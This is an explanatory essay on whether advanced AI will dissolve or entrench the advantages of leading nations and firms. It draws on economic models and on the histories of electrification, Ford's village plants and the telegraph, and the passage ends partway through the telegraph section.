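# Will advanced AI dissolve or entrench the advantages of leading nations and firms?

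## The question and the economic ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that ordinarily takes human thought, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. A handful of companies in a few countries build the strongest systems, but anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use one. Economists disagree about how this will affect the gaps between rich and poor countries and between large and small firms. Output per person in lower-middle-income countries is about one-twentieth of the level in high-income countries, and in low-income countries about one-fiftieth, according to *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

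People made the same two predictions about electricity, the telegraph, the shipping container and the internet, and enough time has passed to check those predictions. Some expected these technologies to spread industry and income around the world, while others expected them to concentrate both among those already ahead.

### Two forecasts

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argues that AI can help poorer countries catch up. In August 2026 he called it a "lifeline" and said "they should seize it." The Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that these countries do not need giant models of their own, though they do have to adapt imported tools to local languages and institutions. The World Bank (2026) thinks that if governments also close the gaps in power, connectivity and skills, AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.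 In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the Bank's economists estimate that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation and could make 18.7% meaningfully more productive. The shares in low- and middle-income countries are 4.5% and 16.2%. Poorer countries therefore have about 3.6 jobs that stand to gain for every job at risk, compared with 1.3 in rich countries.

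Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in Singapore on 7 October 2026 that the AI boom is benefiting China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other places with strong technology industries, but is bypassing most others and adding to inequality (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*, Associated Press). The countries it bypasses still face higher prices for fuel, fertiliser and food, because data centres raise the demand for energy. A week later, the IMF warned that 32 countries account for 95% of world growth (*Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*, Fortune, 2026). That figure alone is weak evidence about AI, since a few dozen large economies produce most of the world's output in any year.

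Gill and Georgieva could both be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Georgieva's evidence is about who earns money from building AI now, while Gill's is about who might gain from using it later. Gill had also warned in June that AI "could widen rather than narrow the gap between rich and poor countries" that lack the right conditions, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). The Bank's economists estimate that developing economies have less than a quarter of data-centre capacity.

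Poor countries have more farming and fewer offices, and Gill disagrees with Chaar and colleagues about whether this helps them. Gill sees it as good news because it leaves few jobs at risk. Chaar and colleagues use three quantities to work out how much a country gains from AI: how much AI improves a given task, what share of the country's tasks AI can do, and how widely people and firms take it up. They argue that having fewer offices leaves AI less to improve, and conclude that this weakness, together with poor schooling, patchy electricity and the price of the tools, risks outweighing advantages such as a young workforce.

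The argument about companies is largely similar. A two-person business can now use AI to do work that once took a department, but the largest firms have the customers, the data and the money.

### Dissolve, entrench or reshuffle

A new technology *dissolves* a lead if the gap between the leaders and the rest shrinks, and *entrenches* it if the same leaders stay ahead and the gap holds or widens. It causes a *reshuffle* if activity stays as concentrated as before but moves to different nations or firms. Any of the three can happen while everyone's income grows. If income per person doubles from $2,000 to $4,000 in a poor country and from $50,000 to $100,000 in a rich one, the poor country is much better off, but the rich country's lead has not dissolved.

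The answer also depends on whether one looks at nations, cities or firms, as the personal computer shows. American companies led the computer industry before and after its arrival, so the United States kept its lead. Within the country, the centre of the industry moved from the towns around Boston, where Digital Equipment and Wang made office computers, to Silicon Valley and Seattle. IBM took an early lead in PCs with a model it launched in 1981, but lost it because it had bought the main parts from outside suppliers and other firms could buy the same ones. By the mid-1990s the largest maker sold only about one PC in ten.

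### General-purpose technologies

A better bread oven makes bakers more productive but does little for anyone else. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an essay in the IMF's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) contrasts it with steam, electricity and computing. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg named inventions like these three *general-purpose technologies* in a 1995 paper. Most industries use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them.

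The last property is the most important in their theory. A faster chip makes it worthwhile to write more ambitious software, which gives customers a reason to want a still faster chip, and their demand pays for the next round of chip design. Each side's investment also benefits the other, which doesn't pay for it in full, so both invest less than would be best for the economy, and the technology takes longer to mature than its promise would suggest. Firms also have to reorganize, as they did when steam moved workers into factories and electricity required new production lines. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work Kishtainy draws on, found that the gains from steam in Britain came only after 1830, about half a century into the Industrial Revolution.

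A technology that every industry can use may either weaken or strengthen the leaders' position. It is open in principle to every country, and latecomers can sometimes skip a stage. Chaar and colleagues observe that poorer countries leapfrogged in communications, with mobile phones, but not in advanced factory automation. A plausible reason is that a phone needs little supporting equipment or expertise, whereas a robot needs engineers, suppliers, steady power and a factory already laid out to suit it. However, follow-on inventions tend to come from the places that adopted the technology first. *From Steam Power to Artificial Intelligence*, from the research institute RFBerlin, links early adoption of the steam engine to lasting regional differences in wages, schooling and firm productivity, and suggests that early adoption of AI may lead to similar differences.

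There is no longer much dispute that AI is a general-purpose technology, though the evidence is still young. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025) finds early signs of all three properties. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) adds a second category, the invention in the method of invention, which is a tool that makes research itself more productive. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth only until everyone has it, while general-purpose technologies and new methods of invention raise it for much longer. A country that starts late on an ordinary innovation can therefore expect to catch up, but one that starts late on a general-purpose technology has to catch up while the technology is still advancing.

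### Why industry gathers in one place

Factories and offices cluster together even where land is expensive and wages are high. Economists call this clustering *agglomeration*, and use the same word for the gains from proximity that sustain it. Alfred Marshall, a Cambridge economist, described three sources of those gains in 1890.

Firms in the same industry benefit from being near each other because they can share workers, suppliers and ideas. In a town with forty machine shops, a shop that wins a big order can hire machinists quickly, and a machinist who loses a job can find another without moving house. Forty shops can also give a specialist toolmaker enough work, which one shop could not. Ideas spread when people talk, watch each other work and change employers, and they reach the next street sooner than the next country.

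Boeri and Silva (2026), in *Marshall at the times of Marshall*, tested the three explanations on Marshall's own Britain. They mapped business owners across some 11,000 parishes in six censuses from 1851 to 1911 and measured which pairs of industries settled near each other. They measured shared workers by tracing individuals between censuses and counting moves between industries, supplier links by using historical tables of what each industry bought from the others, and shared ideas by comparing the wording of patents. Shared workers and shared ideas explained much of the clustering. Supplier links explained little at first, but all three factors grew stronger over the period, supplier links most of all. Studies of modern economies, by contrast, tend to find that workers and suppliers matter more than ideas.

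Agglomeration does not protect every old cluster. The gains Marshall described kept British industry concentrated, but in different towns. In the same censuses, the largest historic cities lost population share while newer centres such as Middlesbrough and Cardiff grew fast, and London roughly kept pace with the country.

### How cheaper transport can concentrate industry and then spread it

Cheaper transport and communication can strengthen a cluster before they loosen it, even if nearness is what holds the cluster together. Paul Krugman and Anthony Venables showed this in *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations* (1995), using a model of two regions, North and South, that are identical in size, tastes and skill. Each can farm or manufacture. Farming has constant returns, so twice the labour gives twice the crop. A factory has a fixed cost, so its average cost falls as it makes more.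 Factories also buy from one another, and in the main example half of a manufacturer's costs go on other manufacturers' goods. Workers cannot move between the regions.

*Trade costs* are all the costs of selling at a distance, including freight, time, information, tariffs and the difficulty of trusting strangers. Krugman and Venables combine them into one number, *t*, which is how many units a firm must ship for one unit to reach the other region. The rest is lost on the way, so *t* = 1 means free trade.

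When *t* = 3, two-thirds of every shipment is lost. Firms need to be near their customers, and both regions have customers, so each region keeps half the factories.

Suppose that by accident North has a few more factories than South. A maker of parts then finds more buyers in North, and a maker of finished goods finds more of its parts there without paying freight on them. Both advantages attract another factory, which makes them stronger. But each new factory also has to share North's customers with the others. When the transport cost *t* is high, this competition outweighs the advantages and North's lead disappears. When *t* falls below a critical value, the lead grows until North is the industrial core and South is left with farming.

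The critical value is

t* = [ (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) × (σ(1 + μ) − 1)/(σ(1 − μ) − 1) ]^(1/(σ − 1))

where μ is the share of a manufacturer's costs that goes on other manufacturers' goods, and σ measures how readily buyers switch from one product to a rival. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 5 the two fractions are 3 and 4.33. Their product is 13, and its fourth root is 1.90. If factories buy less from each other, say μ = 0.3, the threshold drops to 1.42, and if they buy nothing from each other it drops to 1, which means that industry never gathers at all.

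In the main example, cheaper trade makes South poorer in absolute terms. Consumers spend 60% of their income on manufactures, more than one region's workers can supply, so North runs short of labour and its wages rise. A South worker's wage buys as much food as before but fewer manufactured goods, because most of them now come from North and their price includes freight.

As *t* falls further towards 1, having suppliers nearby saves very little, while South's low wages save much more. Factories therefore move from North to South until wages in the two regions are equal. South is certain to gain from this last step. North may lose, though it does not in a variant where people spend 70% of their income on manufactures.

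| Trade cost *t* | Share of a shipment that arrives | Where industry settles | Real wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | one-third | half in each region | equal |
| 2 | one-half | either an even split or a core in one region, depending on history | equal or unequal |
| 1.5 | two-thirds | a core in one region | higher in the core, lower outside it |
| close to 1 | nearly all | factories move back towards low wages | converging |

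Whether falling trade costs spread industry out or concentrate it therefore depends on how high those costs were to begin with, and on who can move. Krugman had earlier built a similar model in which workers could follow the factories. No lasting wage gap opens to draw the factories back out, so cheaper transport concentrates them. People move between the cities of one country far more easily than between countries, so the same fall in trade costs could narrow the gaps between countries while widening those between cities within each country.

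Krugman and Venables' model has only two regions and no capital, and they warned against assuming that what is possible in principle happens in practice. The regions, North and South, start out the same, so neither comes to lead because it deserves to.

Later work makes the return of industry to the poorer region look less certain. In *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography*, Gaspar and Osawa (2025) add research to a model of this kind and let researchers move. Industry spreads out again only if knowledge crosses easily between regions. If knowledge stays mostly local, freer trade only concentrates industry further. They interpret the evidence as a slow shift from local to wider spread, because patents, publications and the internet carry written knowledge, while know-how that people pick up by working side by side still spreads poorly.

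The other condition is low wages, which draw factories back only as long as factories need many workers. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that if robots and software come to do most work, exporting labour-intensive goods, the route to growth that poor countries have taken since the Second World War, would probably stop working. The stage in the last row of the table would then never arrive, even if trade costs fell to almost nothing.

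### Who keeps the profit from an invention

An invention can enrich other firms and ruin the one that created it. David Teece, an economist of business strategy, explained why in a 1986 article. The revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to build a picture of the inside of the body. The British company EMI invented it and brought it to the United States in 1973. The scanner was more complicated than anything hospitals had owned, so they needed training, repairs and a supplier they trusted, and EMI could offer little of that. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and could offer all of it, and they could learn how the scanner worked by taking one apart. Technicare had passed EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon passed Technicare. In 1979, the year EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the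 Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

EMI lacked *complementary assets*, the things a firm needs besides an invention in order to profit from it, such as customers, distribution, data, factories or licences. Under Teece's rule, if an invention is hard to copy, because a patent holds or because the secret can't be learned from the product, the inventor has time to buy or build whatever else it needs. If the invention is easy to copy, it stops being scarce, and the profit goes to whoever owns the scarce complementary asset. Ordinary complementary assets give nobody power. A running shoe, for example, needs little more than a general-purpose factory, and there are plenty of those. The danger to the inventor comes from assets that suit the invention closely and take years to build, like General Electric's sales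 and service network.

EMI may also have been unlucky and badly run. In 1977 the Carter administration began to require government approval before hospitals could buy expensive equipment, which cut the market severely. Teece himself thinks EMI made a strategic mistake by not partnering with a company like Siemens. But the rule still holds, because a firm that must find a partner has to share the profit.

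By this rule, easy copying often entrenches established firms, because they have the customers and the service networks. Teece extends the point to countries, arguing that a mature economy may still be able to invent after it can no longer profit from its inventions.

### Scale bias

Technologies also differ in how much they help large firms compared with small ones. Reichardt (2025), in *Scale-Biased Technical Change and Inequality*, calls this *scale bias* and traces it to the fixed cost a firm pays however little it produces and the cost of each additional unit.

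Suppose technology A has a fixed cost of 10 and a unit cost of 2, and technology B a fixed cost of 100 and a unit cost of 1. Making *q* units costs 10 + 2*q* with A and 100 + *q* with B. At 90 units, both cost 190. A is cheaper for a workshop that makes fewer than 90, and B is cheaper for a factory that makes more.

Before B exists, size makes little difference to unit cost. With A, a workshop making 50 units spends 2.20 on each, and a factory making 500 spends 2.02. When B arrives, the factory's unit cost falls to 1.20 while the workshop's stays at 2.20. B is therefore biased towards large scale, and the factory can now set a price low enough to bankrupt the workshop.

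If A is replaced by something better for small users, with a fixed cost of 5 and a unit cost of 1.5, the break-even point with B rises to 190 units. The workshop's average cost drops to 1.60, while the factory still does best with B at 1.20, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.00 to 0.40. More small producers survive, and the large ones are no worse off. Reichardt's historical examples are steam, which raised the average size of firms, and purchased electricity, which lowered it.

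AI involves both fixed and variable costs, but they fall on different firms. Training a leading model is nearly all fixed cost, which favours a few very large developers. A firm that rents the finished model and pays by use has almost no fixed cost, like a workshop that buys its electricity from a power station. Rebuilding a whole business around AI, however, is expensive. Chaar and colleagues expect such deep adoption to rise much over the next ten years only in countries at the technological frontier.

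## Electrification and the predicted dispersal of industry

Steam power gathered work into big factories and workers into crowded towns. In the 1920s a number of American politicians, industrialists and writers expected electricity to do the opposite. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, proposed a plan called Giant Power to the state legislature in 1925. Very large power stations would burn coal beside the mines in the west of the state, and high-voltage lines would carry the electricity to eastern cities, with branches for small towns and farms along the way. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* recounts that Pinchot expected cheap power to reverse the concentration of industry and end the slums. He also feared that private power companes would form a monopoly, which he called an "evil spider", unless government regulated or owned the network. The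 plan had powerful opponents, and Pennsylvania never carried it out.

Henry Ford had published his own version three years earlier, in an essay called "How Power Will Set Men Free". He blamed the concentration of industry on the concentration of power, and imagined towns of farmers and factory workers strung along the rivers, each running on the water beside it. He believed that America's rivers could turn every wheel and heat every room in the country. Measured against what the United States uses today, he was wrong by a factor of about ten, according to Popular Science's *Why hasn't Henry Ford's ideal power grid become a reality?*

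In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), the critic and historian Lewis Mumford predicted that big cities would lose their lead. Coal had concentrated people at mines, at ports and along railway lines. He thought that electricity, together with the car, the radio and the telephone, would let them spread out again into balanced regions, where a few skilled technicians would run small automated plants in pleasant surroundings. He also expected industrial dominance to pass from Western Europe and the United States to Asia, Africa and South America, because water power and aluminium would displace coal and iron, and those continents had the rivers to generate that power.

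### Ford's village plants

Ford could afford to test the idea. After the First World War he began buying old mills on the River Rouge and other Michigan streams and turning them into small factories that ran on water power. Invention & Technology gives the size of four of them in about 1924:

| Plant | Workers | What they made |
|---|---|---|
| Nankin Mills | 17 | screws and carburettor parts |
| Plymouth | 25 | taps and dies, which cut screw threads |
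| Phoenix | 150 | cutouts, a type of switch for generators |
| Northville | 350 | engine valves |

Ford eventually had 19 such plants within 60 miles of his headquarters in Dearborn. He let the workers off at planting and harvest so that they could also farm. He was nostalgic for his rural boyhood and may also have wanted to keep unions out, according to the University of Maine's *New Segal Book Explores Henry Ford's "Village Industries"*, an article about Howard Segal's history of the plants. Segal found that the plants helped their villages through the Depression and that most workers seem to have preferred them to Detroit.

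Even so, the four plants in the table employed 542 people between them, while Ford's River Rouge complex employed about 100,000 at its peak. The village plants also depended on the big ones. Each made a part or two and sent them to Highland Park or River Rouge for assembly. Ford and his co-author Samuel Crowther wrote in 1926 that the country needed big business, but that big business did not have to be centralized. Ford dispersed some of the buildings, but the company stayed as large as before.

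The plants probably lost money as well. Ford said his costs in the villages were lower than at Highland Park, but he left out idle property and unfinished projects. *Little Plants in the Country* (Segal, 1988) quotes Roscoe Smith, who inspected the plants for efficiency, on a soybean mill at Saline that never made a profit. Smith thought a mill handling 100 tons a day would have done well, but Ford insisted on keeping this one small. The scheme therefore depended on an owner willing to fund it. Ford wanted to copy it across the country but never did, and after he died in 1947 the company closed or sold most of the plants. The valve factory at Northville lasted longest, until 1981.

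Ford had also tried something much larger, offering in 1921 and 1922 to finish the Wilson Dam on the Tennessee River at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and lease it from the government for a century. He talked of a chain of towns along the river that would use hydroelectric power to make aluminium, steel and car parts. Most of the region's members of Congress supported the offer, but the government rejected it.

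### Why a motor suits a small workshop

The forecasters had good engineering reasons to expect industry to disperse. A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine, which turned iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the shafts turned all day however few machines were in use, machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts whatever the order of the work, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole factory until someone repaired it.

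Steam was also expensive in small quantities. Reichardt, whose idea of scale bias rests on the difference between fixed and running costs, calculated both from engineers' figures of the time. Buying, maintaining and operating a 50-horsepower steam engine cost about $1,378 a year before fuel, as much as three or four unskilled workers earned. The equivalent cost of an electric motor of the same size was about 2% of one worker's wage. A 10-horsepower steam engine also burned more than twice as much coal per unit of power as a 100-horsepower one, whereas a small motor was nearly as efficient as a large one. Reichardt reports that in 1909 the average steam engine in American industry had a capacity of 93.4 horsepower and the average electric motor 8.5.

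A small workshop could therefore use only as much power as it needed, provided it could buy electricity. Many large factories installed motors but kept generating their own current with a steam engine, which had a high fixed cost and a low running cost. By 1929 firms of all sizes used electric motors about equally, but small firms mostly bought their power, while large ones were more likely to generate it. Reichardt therefore compares purchased electricity with power that factories generated themselves. The forecast of small, scattered plants depended on how the two compared, not on the motor alone.

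### The slow redesign of the factory

Manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883, but steam engines still provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1900. By 1929 electric motors provided 78%. At first, factory owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Later they adopted group drive, dividing the machines into groups that each had a shorter shaft and its own motor. They could remove the shafts only when they adopted unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor.

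The economic historian Paul David argued that this is why electricity took so long to raise productivity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that it did not pay to scrap a serviceable factory designed around shafts. When firms built new plants in the investment boom of the 1920s, they could design them for unit drive. With no heavy shafting to hold up, the new factories could have a single storey and lighter walls. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved steadily through the building instead of back and forth, and could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

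The figures fit this account. Total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year until 1929. The rate rose in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a shared cause. But David and Wright do not credit electricity alone. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and in the 1920s the inflation-adjusted hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Bought electricity had also become much cheaper.

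The delay looks different in local data. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses census data on 142 industries in 134 urban areas of the United States from 1890 to 1940. Some industries, such as flour milling, already used a great deal of power before electricity arrived, and so had more to gain from it. Early power lines did not reach far, so electricity was cheap mainly within about 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. If electricity raised productivity, productivity in the power-intensive industries should have risen more, relative to other industries, in counties near a hydroelectric plant than in counties far from one. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected an industry equally everywhere, or all the industries in a county equally.

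The study found that by 1900, being near a hydroelectric plant had raised output per worker about 4% more in an industry that used a lot of power (at the 75th percentile) than in one that used little (at the 25th). The difference grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed near that level until 1940. The study found no such difference in 1880, before electricity. Within ten years, rather than decades, the industries that gained had reorganized, with more capital per worker and a wider variety of occupations.

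Fiszbein and colleagues use their own data to reconcile this with David's account. When they ignore location and compare industries across the country, the gains appear only in 1930, matching the long delay David described. They conclude that factories with cheap electricity adapted quickly, and that the national figures moved slowly because most factories didn't have it. On this view, the main barrier was expensive or unavailable power rather than the difficulty of redesigning a factory.

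David and Wright also say that adoption sped up only when utilities cut their prices, so the remaining disagreement is over how much of the delay to attribute to old buildings and machinery. National data can't settle this, because prices fell in the same years that firms built new factories.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tracked individual factories using reports published by North Carolina's labour department between 1905 and 1926. The reports cover 714 cotton mills, many of which Damron could trace from year to year, and thousands of other factories. In 1905 only 5% of the mills used electricity and 82% used steam. By 1926, 83% used electricity and 17% used steam. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to mills that did not. Average wages rose too, but the best-paid workers gained most, and labour's share of the value of output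 fell.

Damron's evidence on why some factories held back supports both sides. Mills that ran on water power were less likely to switch than mills that ran on steam, which Damron attributes to the money they had already sunk in dams and wheels, an explanation close to David's. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to switch, as Fiszbein and colleagues would expect. Damron also found that corporations electrified more often than partnerships and single owners. The motor itself was cheap but converting a factory was expensive, and corporations could probably raise the money more easily.

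### Smaller plants, except where firms were already large

Comparing places that used a lot of electricity with places that used little is not enough to show whether it made factories smaller. A state might have had small factories for other reasons, and those factories might have chosen electricity because it suited them. Reichardt instead used natural resources, which no factory owner chose. States near coal had cheaper steam power, and states with steep, fast rivers had cheaper electricity. Reichardt measured coal reserves as they were before mining began and transport costs as they were before the railways, and included undeveloped sites in the measure of water power. The two resources are almost unrelated across states, with a correlation of 0.03, so their effects can be separated.

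Between 1860 and 1890, a 1% increase in steam capacity per worker raised the average number of workers per firm by an estimated 1.1%. Between 1900 and 1939, a 1% increase in purchased electricity per worker lowered it by an estimated 0.4%.

Several checks make it more likely that electric power was the cause. Firms in states with fast rivers started to shrink relative to firms elsewhere only when electric motors arrived. Industries that used little power showed no effect. Within states, a city's firms were affected mostly by water power outside the city, which rules out water wheels as the cause, because a wheel had to stand next to the factory. However, because Reichardt compares some states with others, the result shows that cheap electricity made firms smaller than they would otherwise have been, not that the typical American factory shrank between 1900 and 1939.

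Fiszbein and colleagues add an exception. They divided the industries in each county by whether the average firm in 1890 was larger or smaller than the median. Where firms had been small, electricity increased output and employment, and the number of firms rose. Output per worker also rose quickly where firms had been large, but employment did not grow and the number of firms fell. The researchers suspect that large firms with few rivals kept the savings as profit, whereas small firms had to cut prices and sell more. They can't test this directly because the census recorded the value of what firms sold but not the quantity.

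Together, the two studies suggest that electricity reduced the advantage of size on average, but that in industries a few big firms already dominated, it strengthened those firms.

The same difference between steam and electricity appears in personal wealth. Reichardt used computer vision to read handwritten Dutch inheritance tax records, which gave the wealth of about 380,000 people who died between 1879 and 1927 in provinces with just over half the country's population. For every additional percentage point of a town's manufacturing workers employed in steam-powered factories, the richest 1%'s share of wealth rose by about 0.2 points between 1880 and 1920. Towns that relied on bought electricity became more equal. Because inequality might have affected which kind of power a town's factories chose, Reichardt also predicted each town's power use from its industries in 1816, long before either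 technology spread, and found the same pattern.

Factory owners gained the most from steam in the textile city of Enschede. Inequality there rose sharply over the period, but the increase disappeared when Reichardt removed 22 families of factory owners from the data. The gap had opened between the owners and everybody else, not between skilled and unskilled workers.

### Why the big cities kept their lead

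Smaller plants could stay in the city, and on the whole they did. Between the 1900 and 1950 censuses, Detroit grew from about 286,000 people to 1.85 million, and New York from 3.4 million to 7.9 million. Ford opened his village plants on the edge of Detroit, then one of the fastest-growing industrial cities in the world, and his company was contributing to that growth.

Electricity made dense cities work better. Lifts and electric lighting made tall buildings practical, street lights made streets usable at night, and subways and electric trains brought in workers from further away. Utilities in California and elsewhere built transmission lines to carry power from remote rivers to customers in the growing cities. Wiring the countryside cost more per customer and brought in less revenue, so private companies put it off, and only about 10% of American farms had electricity by 1930.

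Power was also a small part of manufacturers' production costs, only 0.5 to 3% of the total by Devine's estimate. A factory that moved to a village and got its power free would have saved at most 3%, and could easily have lost more than that by giving up the pool of workers, the nearby suppliers and the exchange of ideas that Marshall had described. The electric motor removed one reason for gathering workers under a single roof, but most of the reasons for gathering factories in one city had nothing to do with how they were powered. Industries that used a lot of power could gain from a site near a dam, which is why Fiszbein and colleagues could detect the effect of hydroelectric plants.

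Pinchot and Ford were closer to the truth about where people would live. Paulina Jaramillo, an energy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Popular Science that what Ford described became the American suburb, except that suburbs grew around cities rather than farms. Cars probably contributed as much as electrification to that growth.

Some industry did move to new regions. Cotton manufacturing was shifting from New England to the South in these decades, and by 1919 it employed 43% of North Carolina's industrial workers. From 1905, the Southern Power Company encouraged the shift by investing in mills that would buy its electricity. But most of the state's mills were still running on steam in 1905, according to Damron's figures, so the industry had begun to move before electricity could have drawn it there. Cheap power is a better explanation for the southern mills' rising productivity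 than for their location.

Mumford's forecast for the world was less accurate. Industrial dominance did not pass to Africa or South America, and East Asia's rise decades later did not rely on water power. A river can power industry only after someone has paid for dams, turbines and lines and found factories to buy the electricity. Countries that were already industrial had the capital, engineers and customers. The United States, which had overtaken Britain before 1914, gained more than Britain did from factory electrification in the 1920s. Fiszbein and colleagues cite David and Wright's argument that a shortage of cheap purchased power held Britain back.

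Regional leads from the steam age could also survive the switch to electricity. *The Virtuous Cycle Between Skills and Technology* (Becker, Dustmann and Ku, 2026) compares Prussian steam engine records from 1875 with German wages from 1975 to 2019, and shows that regions that adopted steam early still had a wage advantage. Regions with more engines per worker also produced more innovations between 1877 and 1918, as electricity was arriving. If steam had helped only as a source of power, the electric motor should have erased that advantage. The lasting effect seems to have come from the skills and firms that grew up around the engines.

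### Who sold the power

While bought electricity was helping small manufacturers, fewer companies were coming to supply it. The economies of scale that had favoured large factories had moved to the power station. A utility with one large generator burned less coal for each unit of power than fifty workshops with an engine each. It could also sell power for lighting in the evening and for motors during the day, which spread the cost of the same equipment over more hours. In the 1880s the Edison company encouraged customers to install motors because daytime sales cost it very little extra. A utility that joined several towns into one network could also shut down the least efficient stations and run the best ones harder.

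David and Wright add a political cause. State governments took over electricity regulation from towns and cities, which made it easier for a company to operate across a whole region. Investors then put money into holding companies, firms that exist to own shares in other firms, and these ran large regional networks from the centre. Between 1914 and 1917 the real price of electricity fell substantially, and utilities overtook factories as the main generators of power. The small factory's new freedom therefore depended on the utilities' growth, because a workshop could do without its own engine only if a large company nearby generated its power.

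By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry in the United States. Pinchot had predicted this concentration more accurately than he had predicted the end of the industrial city. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which forced the largest groups to break up and put the rest under federal supervision.

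## The telegraph and the dominance of large markets and firms

Before the electric telegraph, news travelled about as fast as people did. A letter from New York to New Orleans normally took about two weeks in 1830. In 1844 Samuel Morse opened an experimental line between Baltimore and Washington, which carried messages as patterns of electric current along a single wire. By 1851 telegraph lines covered the United States as far west as the Mississippi, and by 1861 they reached the Pacific coast.

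People hoped the telegraph would promote peace and trade. *The Telegraph in Nineteenth-Century America* (Du Boff, 1984) quotes a Cincinnati newspaper that in 1847 saw it "producing Harmony among Men and Nations". Hiram Sibley, Western Union's first president, argued that the telegraph was as much a missionary of peace as the Church. In 1868 a business journalist expected it to break down the prejudices and customs that stood in the way of trade.

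One observer wrote in 1847 that the telegraph let merchants finish in a day negotiations that took two to four weeks by mail (Yates, 1986, *The Telegraph's Effect on Nineteenth Century Markets and Firms*). A trade journal called the telegraph "the handmaiden of commerce" in 1853, and Du Boff (1980) uses the phrase to describe how readily American business adopted it. If everyone could learn the same prices at the same moment, a merchant in a small town might hope to trade on equal terms with one in New York.

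### Cotton prices on either side of the Atlantic

The forecast was right about prices. When a lasting cable first joined Britain and North America on 28 July 1866, the *New York Evening Post* predicted that it would "tend to equalize prices". Steinwender (2018) tested this in *Real Effects of Information Frictions* using raw cotton, which made up more than half of American exports. Merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to the owners of spinning mills. Newspapers in both cities printed daily prices for the same grade of cotton, along with the date of the latest news from across the Atlantic. Steinwender collected these figures for 604 working days, from one year before the cable to one year after.

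Before the transatlantic cable, slow news kept merchants from responding quickly to changes in demand. Starting on 30 September 1865, demand from the mills pushed the Liverpool price of cotton from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound within two days. The next ship to reach New York carried prices from a week before the rise. The news arrived only on 9 October, when the New York price jumped and merchants shipped an unusually large quantity of cotton. For more than a week they had exported too little because they didn't know that demand in Liverpool had risen.

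The cable cut the average delay from ten working days to 1.3. The average gap between the two prices fell by 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and the variance of the gap fell by 93%. Average daily exports from New York to Liverpool rose by 37%.

Comparing the year before the cable with the year after can mislead, especially when the first began three months after the American Civil War ended. But the cable's timing did not depend on the cotton trade. The project took five attempts over almost ten years, and the weather determined how fast the ship could lay the cable. Steinwender also used delays in the news, which came from storms that slowed some mail ships before 1866 and from cable breakdowns afterward. The price gap varied more on days when the news was older. New York prices also followed the Liverpool price that had just arrived by ship and did not respond to the more recent one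 that had not yet reached New York.

Steinwender estimates that the cable was worth about 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of the gain came from steadier price gaps, because merchants could now send more cotton when Liverpool was short of it and less when it was not. The rest came from increased trade. The business did not become concentrated among a few merchants. Steinwender's index of concentration stayed at about 0.05, roughly the level for twenty firms of equal size. But two years is a short time to look for such a change, and cotton was unusually easy to trade by wire.

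### Open markets and large firms

Yates asks why the telegraph produced busy open markets in some industries and very large firms in others. A manufacturer that needs something done, such as getting its goods to shops, can hire outsiders or do the work itself. Outsiders compete on price, and the manufacturer can replace one that fails. But finding them, comparing their terms and negotiating takes many more messages than instructing its own staff. Cheaper communication helps both arrangements, but it helps hiring outsiders more because that requires more communication. The telegraph's first effect was therefore to favour open markets.

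The second effect came from larger markets. Together with the railway, the telegraph let manufacturers sell to the whole country instead of only their own region. With that many customers, they could afford mass-production machinery with a high fixed cost and a low cost per unit, the kind of technology that Reichardt calls biased towards large scale. Some of them then set up their own distribution because independent agents could not move goods fast enough or lacked the skill to sell and repair them. Yates takes this sequence from the business historian Alfred Chandler. A larger market also has more possible suppliers, so searching it takes more messages, while the number of messages needed inside a firm grows much less.

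Yates predicts which effect wins in an industry from two features of its product. One is whether the product suits only a particular buyer, place or moment, which economists call asset specificity. The other is how much information a buyer needs before ordering it. Open markets should win when a product suits many buyers and buyers need only a few words of description. Large firms should win when neither is true.

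| Product | Does it suit many buyers? | Is it easy to describe? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | yes | yes, by grade | national commodity exchanges |
| Company shares | yes | yes, by an agreed name | a national stock exchange |
| News reports | yes | no | a few suppliers, such as the Associated Press |
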